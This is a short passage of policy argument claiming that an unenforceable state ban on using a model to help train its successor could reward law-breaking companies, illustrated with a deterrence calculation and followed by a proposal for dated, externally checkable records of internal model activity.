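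The argument is strongest when the unenforceable rule is a ban. Suppose a state forbids developers to let a model help train its successor, and breaking the ban is worth $500 million to a company. If the chance of being fined is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter a company that considers only money. Companies that obeyed out of principle would fall behind, and the most capable internal models would end up with the companies most willing to break the law. That could be more dangerous than having no ban. A state that wants a ban should first require dated records of what every internal model does and give someone outside the company the right to check them.
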